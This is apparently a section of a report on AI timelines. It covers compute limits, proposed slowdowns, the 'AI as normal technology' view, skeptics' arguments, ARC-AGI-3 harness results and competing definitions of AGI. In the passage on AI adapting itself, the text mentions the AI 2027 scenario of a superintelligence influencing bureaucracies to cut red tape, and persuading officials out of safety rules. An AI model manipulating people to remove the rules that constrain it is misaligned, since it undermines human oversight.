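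Slower compute growth would have a much larger effect if Whitfill and colleagues are right that algorithmic progress itself depends on growing compute. On a log scale, growth of 1.4 times a year is only about a fifth as fast as fivefold growth, so the doubling time would become about 17 months and the horizon would reach only 110 hours by the end of 2028. The forecast therefore depends more on whether algorithms can keep improving without ever more compute than on exactly when money or electricity runs short.

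New measurements could distinguish between some of these curves fairly soon. By the end of 2027, the exponential in the table reaches about 490 hours and the logistic 89, a difference larger than METR's usual error. To detect it, METR would need enough tasks that take several weeks or months.

### New sources of growth

People who expect the trends to hold reply that developers will again find something new to scale. In February, Ben West of METR asked Ord whether capabilities continuing to rise in a straight line through 2026 would show that developers had found a new S-curve to stack on the old one. Ord replied that he expected a bit of a slowdown during the year, though not necessarily much. So far neither METR's chart nor Epoch's index shows one, which counts slightly against his view, but his main prediction was about 2027 and later.

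The reply also has a weakness. Reinforcement learning could grow a million-fold because it started as a tiny part of the budget, and any replacement would need similar room to grow. The most plausible candidate is AI research done by AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI and none to faster growth in compute, according to Infobae. METR saw no major obstacle over the next 12 months.

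METR is not confident in that last conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation, finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, Anthropic's recent progress depends on inputs that Ord and others expect to run short. Even METR's more favourable reading extends only to late 2027, before most of the limits on electricity, money and text would take effect.

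### Deliberate slowdowns

Developers or governments may also slow AI progress on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that the industry must slow down enough to develop AI safely. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The laws would also let regulators hold back models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that one provision is a waiting period, possibly 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

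Anthropic has begun to slow down on its own. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It has also introduced a 14-day waiting period on a trial basis and says it moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety work. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay.

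A single six-week delay makes little difference to the long-run trend. If the whole field stopped for that long and then resumed at the old rate, the projection for the end of 2028 would fall from 4,900 hours to about 3,800. A waiting period for every model could slow growth much more. If developers produce a new generation every six months and the wait adds two or three months to each cycle, the doubling time would stretch from 3.6 months to between 4.8 and 5.4, and the projection would fall to between 1,000 and 1,500 hours. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

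Nobody knows how likely such rules are. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI too powerful for people to control. Karpf doubts that AI companies should regulate themselves at all, and points out that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning.

Most forecasts of AI progress leave these choices out, but a forecaster can allow for them. Suppose she gives a 60% chance of some milestone by 2030 without intervention and a 20% chance with it. If she also thinks intervention has a 30% chance, her overall forecast should be

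0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%.

Forecasters who publish only the 60% figure should say what would count as intervention. If growth slows, records of how much available compute developers chose not to use would help show whether rules or shortages caused the slowdown.

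## The view that AI will spread slowly through the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, whether or not its progress slows. They made the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, and are now expanding it into a book. They chose the word "normal" to argue against seeing AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, but many readers have wrongly taken it to mean minor. They later wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title.

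### Four stages

The essay adapts an older theory of how innovations spread, in which a few enthusiasts try a new product first and most people wait to see how well it works for them. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for a conference talk, *AI as Normal Technology*.

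| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers find new ways to build and train models | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and some knowledge requires experiments on people |
| Applications | Companies turn models into products | An AI code editor | Products have to work in conditions that developers cannot simulate |
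| Adoption | Individuals start using the products | People making simple apps with AI | Learning takes time and habits change slowly |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation | Many people have to agree to the change |

The stages form a loop, because developers improve their methods and products by watching how people use them. Adaptation is the least predictable stage. Air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, even though the disadvantages of the delay are obvious.

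### Reliability and learning from use

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between being able to do a task and doing it dependably. One of their examples is a sepsis-prediction tool made by Epic, a hospital software company. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

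This gap matters to employers. Suppose a clerk takes 60 minutes to settle an insurance claim and 15 minutes to check one settled by an AI system, and has to start again if the system got it wrong. At 90% accuracy, the average claim takes 15 + 0.1 × 60 = 21 minutes of the clerk's time. At 99%, it takes 15.6 minutes. Cutting errors tenfold saves about five minutes per claim, while skipping the check would save another 15. But the firm can skip the check only if it knows that the remaining errors will cost it little money, which it can't learn from an accuracy score. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and a colleague proposed in February 2026 that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

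Some of the knowledge needed for reliability comes only from use. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers had to put each version on real roads to collect the data for the next one. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra distinguishes two delays: developers have to wait for the data, and people may refuse to be test subjects in the meantime. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman explains in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* that much of the knowledge needed in offices is tacit or a trade secret. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies allow only slowly.

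*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades reflect how much data present AI needs, and future AI may need far less. (LeCun uses the same comparison as evidence against present methods.) This is a good reply about learning, but a company must also prove that its car is safe. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a car does no worse, a company needs about 250 million miles without a death. A fleet of 2,500 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take two years. Better AI does not remove this delay, but the delay is a matter of years, and a larger fleet would shorten it.

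### Why faster research would not be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because benefits and harms arise mainly when people use AI, not when companies develop it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a technology needs five years of research, four years of product development, six years for people to learn to use it and ten years for organisations to adapt. If AI makes the research s times faster, then

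total time = 5 ÷ s + 20 years.

Research that is ten times faster reduces the total from 25 years to 20.5, and even instant research leaves 20.

The same thing can happen within a single job. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of the work that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation or another outside constraint holds up the rest. In law, competition can also cancel the gains, because if both sides in a lawsuit can write documents faster, each may have more to read.

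But if AI also made the other three stages five times faster, the total would fall to 4.5 years. The formula doesn't help decide who is right, because *AI 2027* argues that sufficiently advanced AI would speed up those stages too.

### The electrification of factories

Narayanan and Kapoor use electrification as their historical model. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, according to Faster, Please! The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), when economists were puzzled that innovations such as microelectronics had not raised measured productivity.

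The gain was very large when it came. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) measures it in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the capital and labour used to produce it. In American manufacturing, this grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, or less than 35% in total, and then by 76% between 1919 and 1929. The surge began almost 40 years after the first power stations opened.

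Much of the delay came from the design of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so its owners stacked the floors around the engine. At first, owners who switched to electricity mostly kept this arrangement and used each motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines. The large savings came from giving every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-storey buildings, and alter one department without stopping the others. This required a new factory, and it made no sense to scrap an old one that still worked. Electricity from the grid also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914–1917.

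David and Wright argue that technology alone does not explain the surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers more reason to use labour efficiently. The 1920s were also a good time to invest in new factories. The 40-year lag therefore depended partly on circumstances unrelated to electricity, which makes it a poor guide to how long other major technologies will take.

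The comparison with AI works for procedures, because a company that gives its staff a chatbot without changing any of its procedures resembles a factory owner who replaced the steam engine and kept the shafts. It works less well for capital, because AI runs over the internet on computers that companies already have. Old software and contracts hold companies back too, but they are usually easier to replace than a building. Later technologies have also raised productivity sooner. An article from the IMF (2025) finds that the productivity gains from information technology were unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early impact of steam.

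Electrification is also a poor precedent for the view that change will be gradual throughout. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s, and a forecaster who extended the trend of the previous 30 years would have missed the acceleration. We would expect small gains from AI today whether or not a similar surge is coming.

### Faster adoption

One objection is that software spreads much faster than machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI companies can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, but reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also dismiss the statistic that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, since it apparently took about another year to reach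 200 million.

A standard formula from marketing research, the Bass model, helps to show what is wrong with the statistic:

share of non-users who adopt in a year = p + q × share of people who already use the product.

Here p measures how many people try a product on their own, and q measures how strongly existing users influence the rest. Adoption in a product's first two months mostly reflects p. The spread of AI through ordinary firms probably depends much more on q, because managers want to see results from similar firms before adopting it.

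Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that the use of reasoning models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. One product update removed a barrier that had lasted nearly a year. This suggests that better products can quickly remove some of the limits on adoption, though it is little evidence about adaptation, since no organisation had to change.

The *AI 2027* group also argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions, even though hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The figures differ so much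 partly because "clinical decisions" can cover much more than diagnosis. Neither figure shows how often doctors changed a treatment because of what they read, which is what matters for the effect on medicine.

### AI that does the adapting

Newman suggests a more fundamental objection that people with short timelines might raise. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI system could adapt itself to the job. *AI 2027* makes a similar point by comparing the use of AI to consulting a paralegal or a staffer, which does not require a new office. An agent might also read a company's files, ask employees how they do things and write the software that connects it to the old systems. Electric motors could not help redesign factories, so the history of electrification is weak evidence against this possibility.

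Adapting would still require people to make decisions, such as who is liable for a mistake and whose department shrinks. Newman replies that some firms or countries could skip these arguments and out-compete the rest, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. This is plausible for software and advertising, but much less so for hospitals and banks, which can't operate without a licence.

The *AI 2027* group's main argument depends little on how quickly ordinary firms adopt AI. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and can adopt a new model the day it is ready. If using AI speeds up their research enough to produce superintelligence, the group expects the superintelligence to help overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group acknowledges that industry faces more barriers, since companies would have to build robots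 and refit factories, but does not think these are insurmountable.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. That is true, but it might persuade people to remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. The prediction about persuasion matters a great deal here, because officials who cannot be talked out of safety rules do slow the spread of AI. Experiments in which AI changes people's opinions or gets them to give to charity don't settle whether that prediction is right, since neither result is clearly against the person's interests.

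### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities, but wrote that they had tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology (*AI as Normal Technology*, introduction). Besides their predictions about persuasion and forecasting, they predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. The view is hard to refute partly because it is also a recommendation. Newman reduces it to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to keep supervising AI. If people stopped supervising it, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that society had ignored their advice.

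They plan to build a better test of their view by turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They think such capability is necessary for transformation but not always sufficient. If agents crossed that threshold in accounting, for example, little change in the profession after five years would support their view, while radical change within two years would be strong evidence against it.

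In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan kept the thesis but conceded more about AI's capabilities. Writing with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology* that May, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. They pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work almost alone for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks. In an interview with Mounk that year, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the effects to take "decades, not months or years".

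They also said that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They were replying to Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) accepts their account of jobs but not of safety. On misuse, they argue instead that society can strengthen its defences.

The clearest change concerns AI that improves itself. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to this, and admitted in a footnote that such AI would make them more likely to be wrong. In July 2026 Narayanan said in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the whole framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

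That condition needs a number for how steep growth must be to count against Narayanan's view, because *AI 2027* also predicts continuous growth that becomes extremely steep, not a discontinuity. Without that number, both sides could accept METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and still disagree about whether it counts against him.

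## The view that current methods will not reach general intelligence

Another group of skeptics thinks language models themselves lack some ability that general intelligence requires, and that neither more computing power nor more time for firms to adapt will supply it. These skeptics disagree about which ability is missing, so a result that refutes one of their arguments may not refute the others.

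In March 2025, AAAI published a poll alongside its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. The poll had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, and 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not be typical of the field. The wording is also vague. Some respondents may have taken it to mean training bigger models on more text, while others may have included reinforcement learning and longer thinking. Respondents who answered "unlikely" may still expect AGI soon if they think somebody will quickly find what current approaches lack.

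### Marcus on symbols and reliability

Marcus argues that a neural network approximates the statistics of its training data, so it does well on familiar cases and fails unpredictably on others. He thinks reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules. For example, a program that contains the rule for addition can add numbers of any length, while a network that has only seen examples may make mistakes on numbers longer than those in its examples. He doesn't think AGI is impossible, and he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for it in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

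Marcus used to publish lists of questions that models got wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that later models fixed most of those errors. Marcus replied that models had become more likely to get any given example right but that the underlying problem remained. The reply may be correct, but it means no list of fixed errors could be evidence against his view.

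On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expected it to have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and to perform best where a computer can check the answer. His prediction will be wrong if Astra or its successors prove dependable at ordinary office work that has no clear right answer.

Marcus, writing with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, also argues that a system can produce the right output through the wrong process. Experimenters trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could then sort photographs they had never seen, but nobody infers that pigeons reason abstractly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same final ratings. When there was little evidence, however, people tended to lower their confidence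 or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. That is a weakness, but a different process limits a system only where it leads to different results, so critics still need to identify where the results will differ.

### LeCun on world models

LeCun thinks text is too poor a source of experience. By his reckoning, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

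16,000 × 3,600 × (2 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

That is about twice the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1, at four bytes per token. From what it sees, a child learns how objects behave and what its own actions will do. LeCun wants AI systems to learn the same way, by watching video and predicting how a simplified description of the scene will change, instead of predicting every pixel. He calls the result a world model, and a system that has one could plan by predicting the outcomes of different actions.

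He has also argued that long answers are bound to go wrong. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If the chance of an error at each token, e, is 0.1%, the formula gives a 1,000-token answer a 37% chance of being correct and a 10,000-token answer almost no chance. Yet models now solve hard mathematics problems in answers tens of thousands of tokens long. The formula does not apply because it assumes that errors are permanent, and models often correct theirs.

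The argument from experience has held up better, although one of LeCun's examples has failed. In a 2022 interview, he doubted that any model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models soon answered such questions correctly. But describing a push is much easier than clearing a table, and his view still implies that no system built around a language model will learn household jobs in unfamiliar homes as quickly as a person does. Someone who defines AGI by cognitive tasks alone could accept this and still expect current methods to achieve it.

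### Mitchell on abstraction

Melanie Mitchell questions what we can infer from a machine's test score. Like Brooks, she warns that a machine that passes a bar exam may lack the other abilities we would expect of a person who passed it.

To test whether a solver has a concept, Melanie Mitchell and two colleagues made ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles in groups that each vary one idea, such as "inside" or "above". A solver that understands "inside" should get nearly the whole group right, while one that relies on a coincidence will get only some of it. Mitchell later found that models often give a shortcut as their rule. This predicts that accuracy should drop when designers change a puzzle so that the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. If models still answered correctly and stated the intended rule, little of the objection would remain, at least for puzzles. This is probably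 the easiest of the critics' claims to test.

### Karpathy on continual learning

Developers normally stop adjusting a model's internal connections when they release it, so it doesn't learn from the work it does for customers. In an October 2025 interview, Karpathy said AGI was a decade away and named this lack of continual learning as one of the main defects of AI agents. His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had earlier compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after a mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, which wouldn't teach anyone to play however good the notes were.

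A developer could keep training the model while it works, but networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, and each customer might then need a separate model. Optimists think notes will be good enough, because a model can reread thousands of pages in moments. Patel's comparison implies instead that an agent that keeps notes on a job for six months will stop improving long before a human recruit would. An employer could test this by counting the corrections each needs per week.

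### Chollet and the ARC-AGI series

Chollet separates skill from intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A chess program may be extremely skilled, but its developers can produce that skill by training it on millions of practice games. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run his benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its tests use puzzles that ordinary people can solve and that nobody should be able to prepare for.

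| Version | What it asks | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several rules or steps | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn and win an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

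The contest winners worked with limited hardware, so the early scores in the first two rows understate what larger systems could have done at the time. Even with the same limits, the best entry on the first version reached 55.5% by 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

Results on the first version of ARC-AGI support part of Chollet's case. Developers made language models vastly larger between 2019 and 2024, but the models still did badly on the test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that even the base models of early 2026 score poorly on it if they can't reason at length before answering. Scaling up pretraining alone was therefore not enough, as Chollet had said. But "current methods" now include long reasoning, and reasoning models did succeed on the test.

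The foundation suspects that some of that success came from preparation. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model referred in its reasoning to "Magenta (6)". ARC puzzles use 6 for magenta, but nobody had told the model this or mentioned ARC. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC data in training. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and train it on the solutions, which would leave very little new in the real test.

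ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder to prepare for. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a cursor. There are no instructions, so the player must find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a typical successful human:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)².

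Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, so a system that completes only the first three of five can score at most 40%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of the public games that the average human tester would score 48% on ARC-AGI-3. News reports often give the human score as 100%, which is misleading because the foundation let ten members of the public try each game and kept the games that at least two of them finished.

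### Why Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that shows a model each new situation, passes on its moves and controls how much of the past it can see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

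OpenAI had found the cause in July, when it investigated the poor results of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game from scratch each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When the reasoning was kept and the history condensed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

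Memory mattered more to Astra's score than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

The Standard harness is fairer for ranking companies' models. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses, and the Astra score comparable to Sol's is 62.7%. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize can reply that a true AGI should manage with its own notes, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had listed memory among the abilities the new benchmark would test. But the adapter only returns the model's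 own thoughts to it and contains no hints about the games.

Some harnesses do contain hints. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Most of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score came from the researchers. The adapter's gain held across the private games, which outsiders have not seen.

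### What Astra's result means for Chollet's argument

ARC Prize measures how efficiently a player learns by the number of actions it takes. Before launch, the foundation expected AI to need many more actions than people, even when it could finish a game. Astra, in the adapter, used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that its expectation was wrong.

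However, the measure counts only what a system experiences inside the game, and Astra had far more prior experience than any person has. OpenAI may also have trained it on similar games, which outsiders can't check. Astra was also much more expensive than people. Its best run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small worlds with fixed rules and a definite way to win.

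When he announced o3's result in 2024, Chollet suggested that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That prediction could fail. AI took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 and about six months on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation, but few ordinary people find that easy. If it can't find another task that is easy for them but hard for AI, then by Chollet's standard the gap between AI and AGI would seem to have nearly closed.

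### Did rules and tools produce the recent gains?

Marcus's general answer to results like these, given at the World Science Festival, is that most of the progress of the last couple of years came from the harness rather than from scaling. He said the harness "is really symbolic AI" because it uses loops, conditional rules and interpreters that run Python code. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* he adds that companies have quietly adopted such methods while still claiming that scaling alone will work.

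ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of this than Claude Code's leaked code, because ARC Prize varied the model and the harness separately. Switching from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness raised the score by 55 points, and then switching Astra to the adapter added another 37. The split might be different if the harness were changed before the model, so the figures are rough. Still, the better model contributed at least as much to the gain as the better harness, which is hard to reconcile with Marcus's "most".

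The adapter is also a poor example of symbolic AI. It gives a neural network its own earlier reasoning, some of it condensed, and applies no rules about the problem. Code played a larger part in a separate ARC Prize experiment, in which Astra could run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. This is classical AI of the kind Marcus has in mind. But Astra wrote the programs itself, and its 99.9% score came from a different run without that setup.

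Marcus bases his claim of vindication mainly on Astra's notes. While playing, the model invented a shorthand for the objects, the controls and its plans. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn number, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction the player faces. Marcus found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds explicit symbolic models of the world.

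Marcus has a point that a system seems to need something like explicit variables and rules to do well in unfamiliar games, and critics who dismissed symbols altogether were wrong. But if a network can learn to write and use symbols by itself, engineers don't need to build a separate symbolic component, and more training of the same sort might improve the skill further. Marcus could answer, as he has complained, that nobody outside OpenAI knows what Astra contains. However, until OpenAI describes the system, its secrecy doesn't support either side.

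The dispute is partly about what counts as current methods. The claim that bigger models trained on more text will not be enough has held up well, and many people who expect AGI soon would now agree with it. The claim that no system built around language models will reach general intelligence is much stronger, and evidence for the first claim is not evidence for it.

### The case that AGI is already here

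In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that current AI already has human-level general intelligence. They cite the breadth of what models can do, from passing for human in conversation to helping with mathematical research. They think critics set a standard that no person meets. Einstein could not speak every language, and people often make silly mistakes, yet we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. The researchers also argue that an intelligent system doesn't have to work like a human brain.

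Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that the Turing test is easy to game, as the chatbot Eugene Goostman showed with a few conversational tricks. They also think Chen and his co-authors have weakened the meaning of AGI. The reply about the Turing test is fair but does not refute Chen and his co-authors' main argument, which rests on competence across many fields. That argument is weaker when it compares AI's errors with human ones, because AI's uneven abilities make its mistakes harder to predict than a colleague's.

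OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly said at the launch of Astra that people may look back and conclude that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Marcus called Huang's statement an attempt to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

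In OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra laid out a circuit board, drafted a tax return and formatted a legal contract while it searched for food and booked a tennis court, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But a demonstration shows only that a system can do something once, and broader tests gave mixed results. Astra's FrontierMath score was near-perfect, but OpenAI reports that it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers business tasks that involve several steps and applications. Live Science reports that Astra did no better than Sol on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and worse on the firm's tests of customer support and of reasoning over long documents.

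Some of the criticism of Astra's scores is overdone. Live Science notes that OpenAI's draft announcement gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6% and the final version 99.9%, and quotes two Stanford researchers who see such changes as a sign of hunting for the best result. ARC Prize's own results include both figures, at different reasoning-effort settings. OpenAI did pick the higher one, but this made little difference, since the lowest of the six adapter scores was 96.7%.

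### How the verdict changes with the definition

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including Marcus and Bengio, try to make the question measurable. They define AGI as an AI system that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, knowledge and several kinds of memory, and weight each at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories, the weakness behind Karpathy's objection. A model with perfect scores on everything else would still fall short, at 90%, and the definition does not let a very large working memory make up for the gap.

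A stricter standard, called "humans in the cloud", is AI that an employer could hire in place of any remote worker and leave to learn the job. Meeting it requires reliability and continual learning as well as knowledge. A patient who can't form new memories may still be highly intelligent, which fits the argument in Nature, but could not hold most jobs.

Economic definitions of AGI are based on what AI accomplishes, not how. *AGI is what you want it to be* quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly used a sum of money instead. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives this as $100 billion in revenue, although the original press reports said profit. A company could reach either figure by selling a useful but narrow product to enough people. Earlier in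 2026, Huang used an even easier test, an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World.

| Definition | What it requires | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and co-authors | Broad competence comparable to an individual person's | Yes, and so did earlier models |
| ARC Prize | Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as people do | In small games; unknown elsewhere |
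| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult in ten abilities | Probably not, because of memory |
| OpenAI | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not on present evidence |
| OpenAI's contract with Microsoft | $100 billion | Depends on sales, not on abilities |
| Humans in the cloud | Replacing any remote worker, including learning the job | No |

Marcus prefers the ten tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. In September, he thought Astra could do one or two of them.

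Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments and that economic definitions are a recent dilution. But both meanings are old, so neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to the original one. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 to discuss a kind of work, fully automated military production and operations. Others adopted it because they thought their field had become absorbed in single tasks such as chess, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*.

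All the definitions based on abilities require one system to have them together. AGI Society makes this point about OpenAI's proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Combining the best results of several models can therefore make AI look more general than any system available to customers.

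## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

How much AI speeds up its own development matters to every camp. If present methods lack something that general intelligence requires, AI systems might help researchers find it. They might also find better algorithms that partly make up for a shortage of chips or money. People did nearly all the research behind the trends since 2019. If better AI now makes research faster, and faster research makes AI better still, extrapolating those trends will underestimate progress over the next few years. If the effect is weak, the trends are as good a guide as before, and the reasons for expecting them to slow still apply.

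### Faster coding and faster research

Research uplift is the factor by which AI increases how much research the same people complete with the same chips. It can be much smaller than the speedup on any one task.

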